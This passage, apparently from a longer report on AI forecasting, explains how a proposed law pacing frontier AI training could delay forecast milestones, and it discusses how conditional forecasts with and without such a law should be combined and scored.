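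### Forecasts that depend on policy

All these dates also depend on whether people choose to slow AI down. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined a law for the leading laboratories in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would let governments block risky training and require a laboratory to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. According to Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), the American midterm elections made strong AI legislation much more likely, though President Trump would still have to sign it.

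These 90-day waits would add up if one followed every new generation of models. If laboratories produce a generation every six months and a milestone is ten generations away, they would reach it in five years without the rule and in about seven and a half with it. The same proportional delay would move a milestone expected at the end of 2050 to about 2062. These are upper estimates, because laboratories could do other useful work while they waited, and the rule would apply only to much stronger models.

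A forecaster can give separate probabilities for a milestone with and without a strict AI law. Suppose they give it a 70% chance of arriving by 2050 without the law and a 40% chance with it, and think the law has a 50% chance of passing. Their overall forecast is 55%. If the law passes, the forecast should drop to 40%, even though nobody has learned anything new about the technology. A reader who saw only the drop might wrongly conclude that AI had progressed more slowly than expected.

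If a forecaster gives one probability for a milestone with a strict AI law and another without it, only one of the two forecasts can ever be scored, because only one of the conditions will come true. The difference between the probabilities is also not necessarily the effect of the law. Governments are more likely to act when AI is advancing quickly, so a world with a strict law may be one in which the milestone was already close. A forecaster could then reasonably give a higher probability with the law than without it, even while believing that the law causes delay.

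The 2023 survey's median forecast of 2047 was conditional on science continuing without major disruption. If governments hold AI back for years, defenders of the forecast could say this condition was not met, and the survey has no rule for deciding whether they would be right.

The predictions about mathematics depend less on policy than the others do. A law that delayed new models would not stop people from using the existing ones, which have already solved hundreds of problems, and many mathematicians have only begun to try them. Gowers thought in May that even if progress suddenly stalled, people would find it very difficult to compete with AI at solving problems. The prediction that AI will build new theory depends more on policy, because no existing system has clearly shown that it can do this. A long delay could easily push that milestone past 2050.
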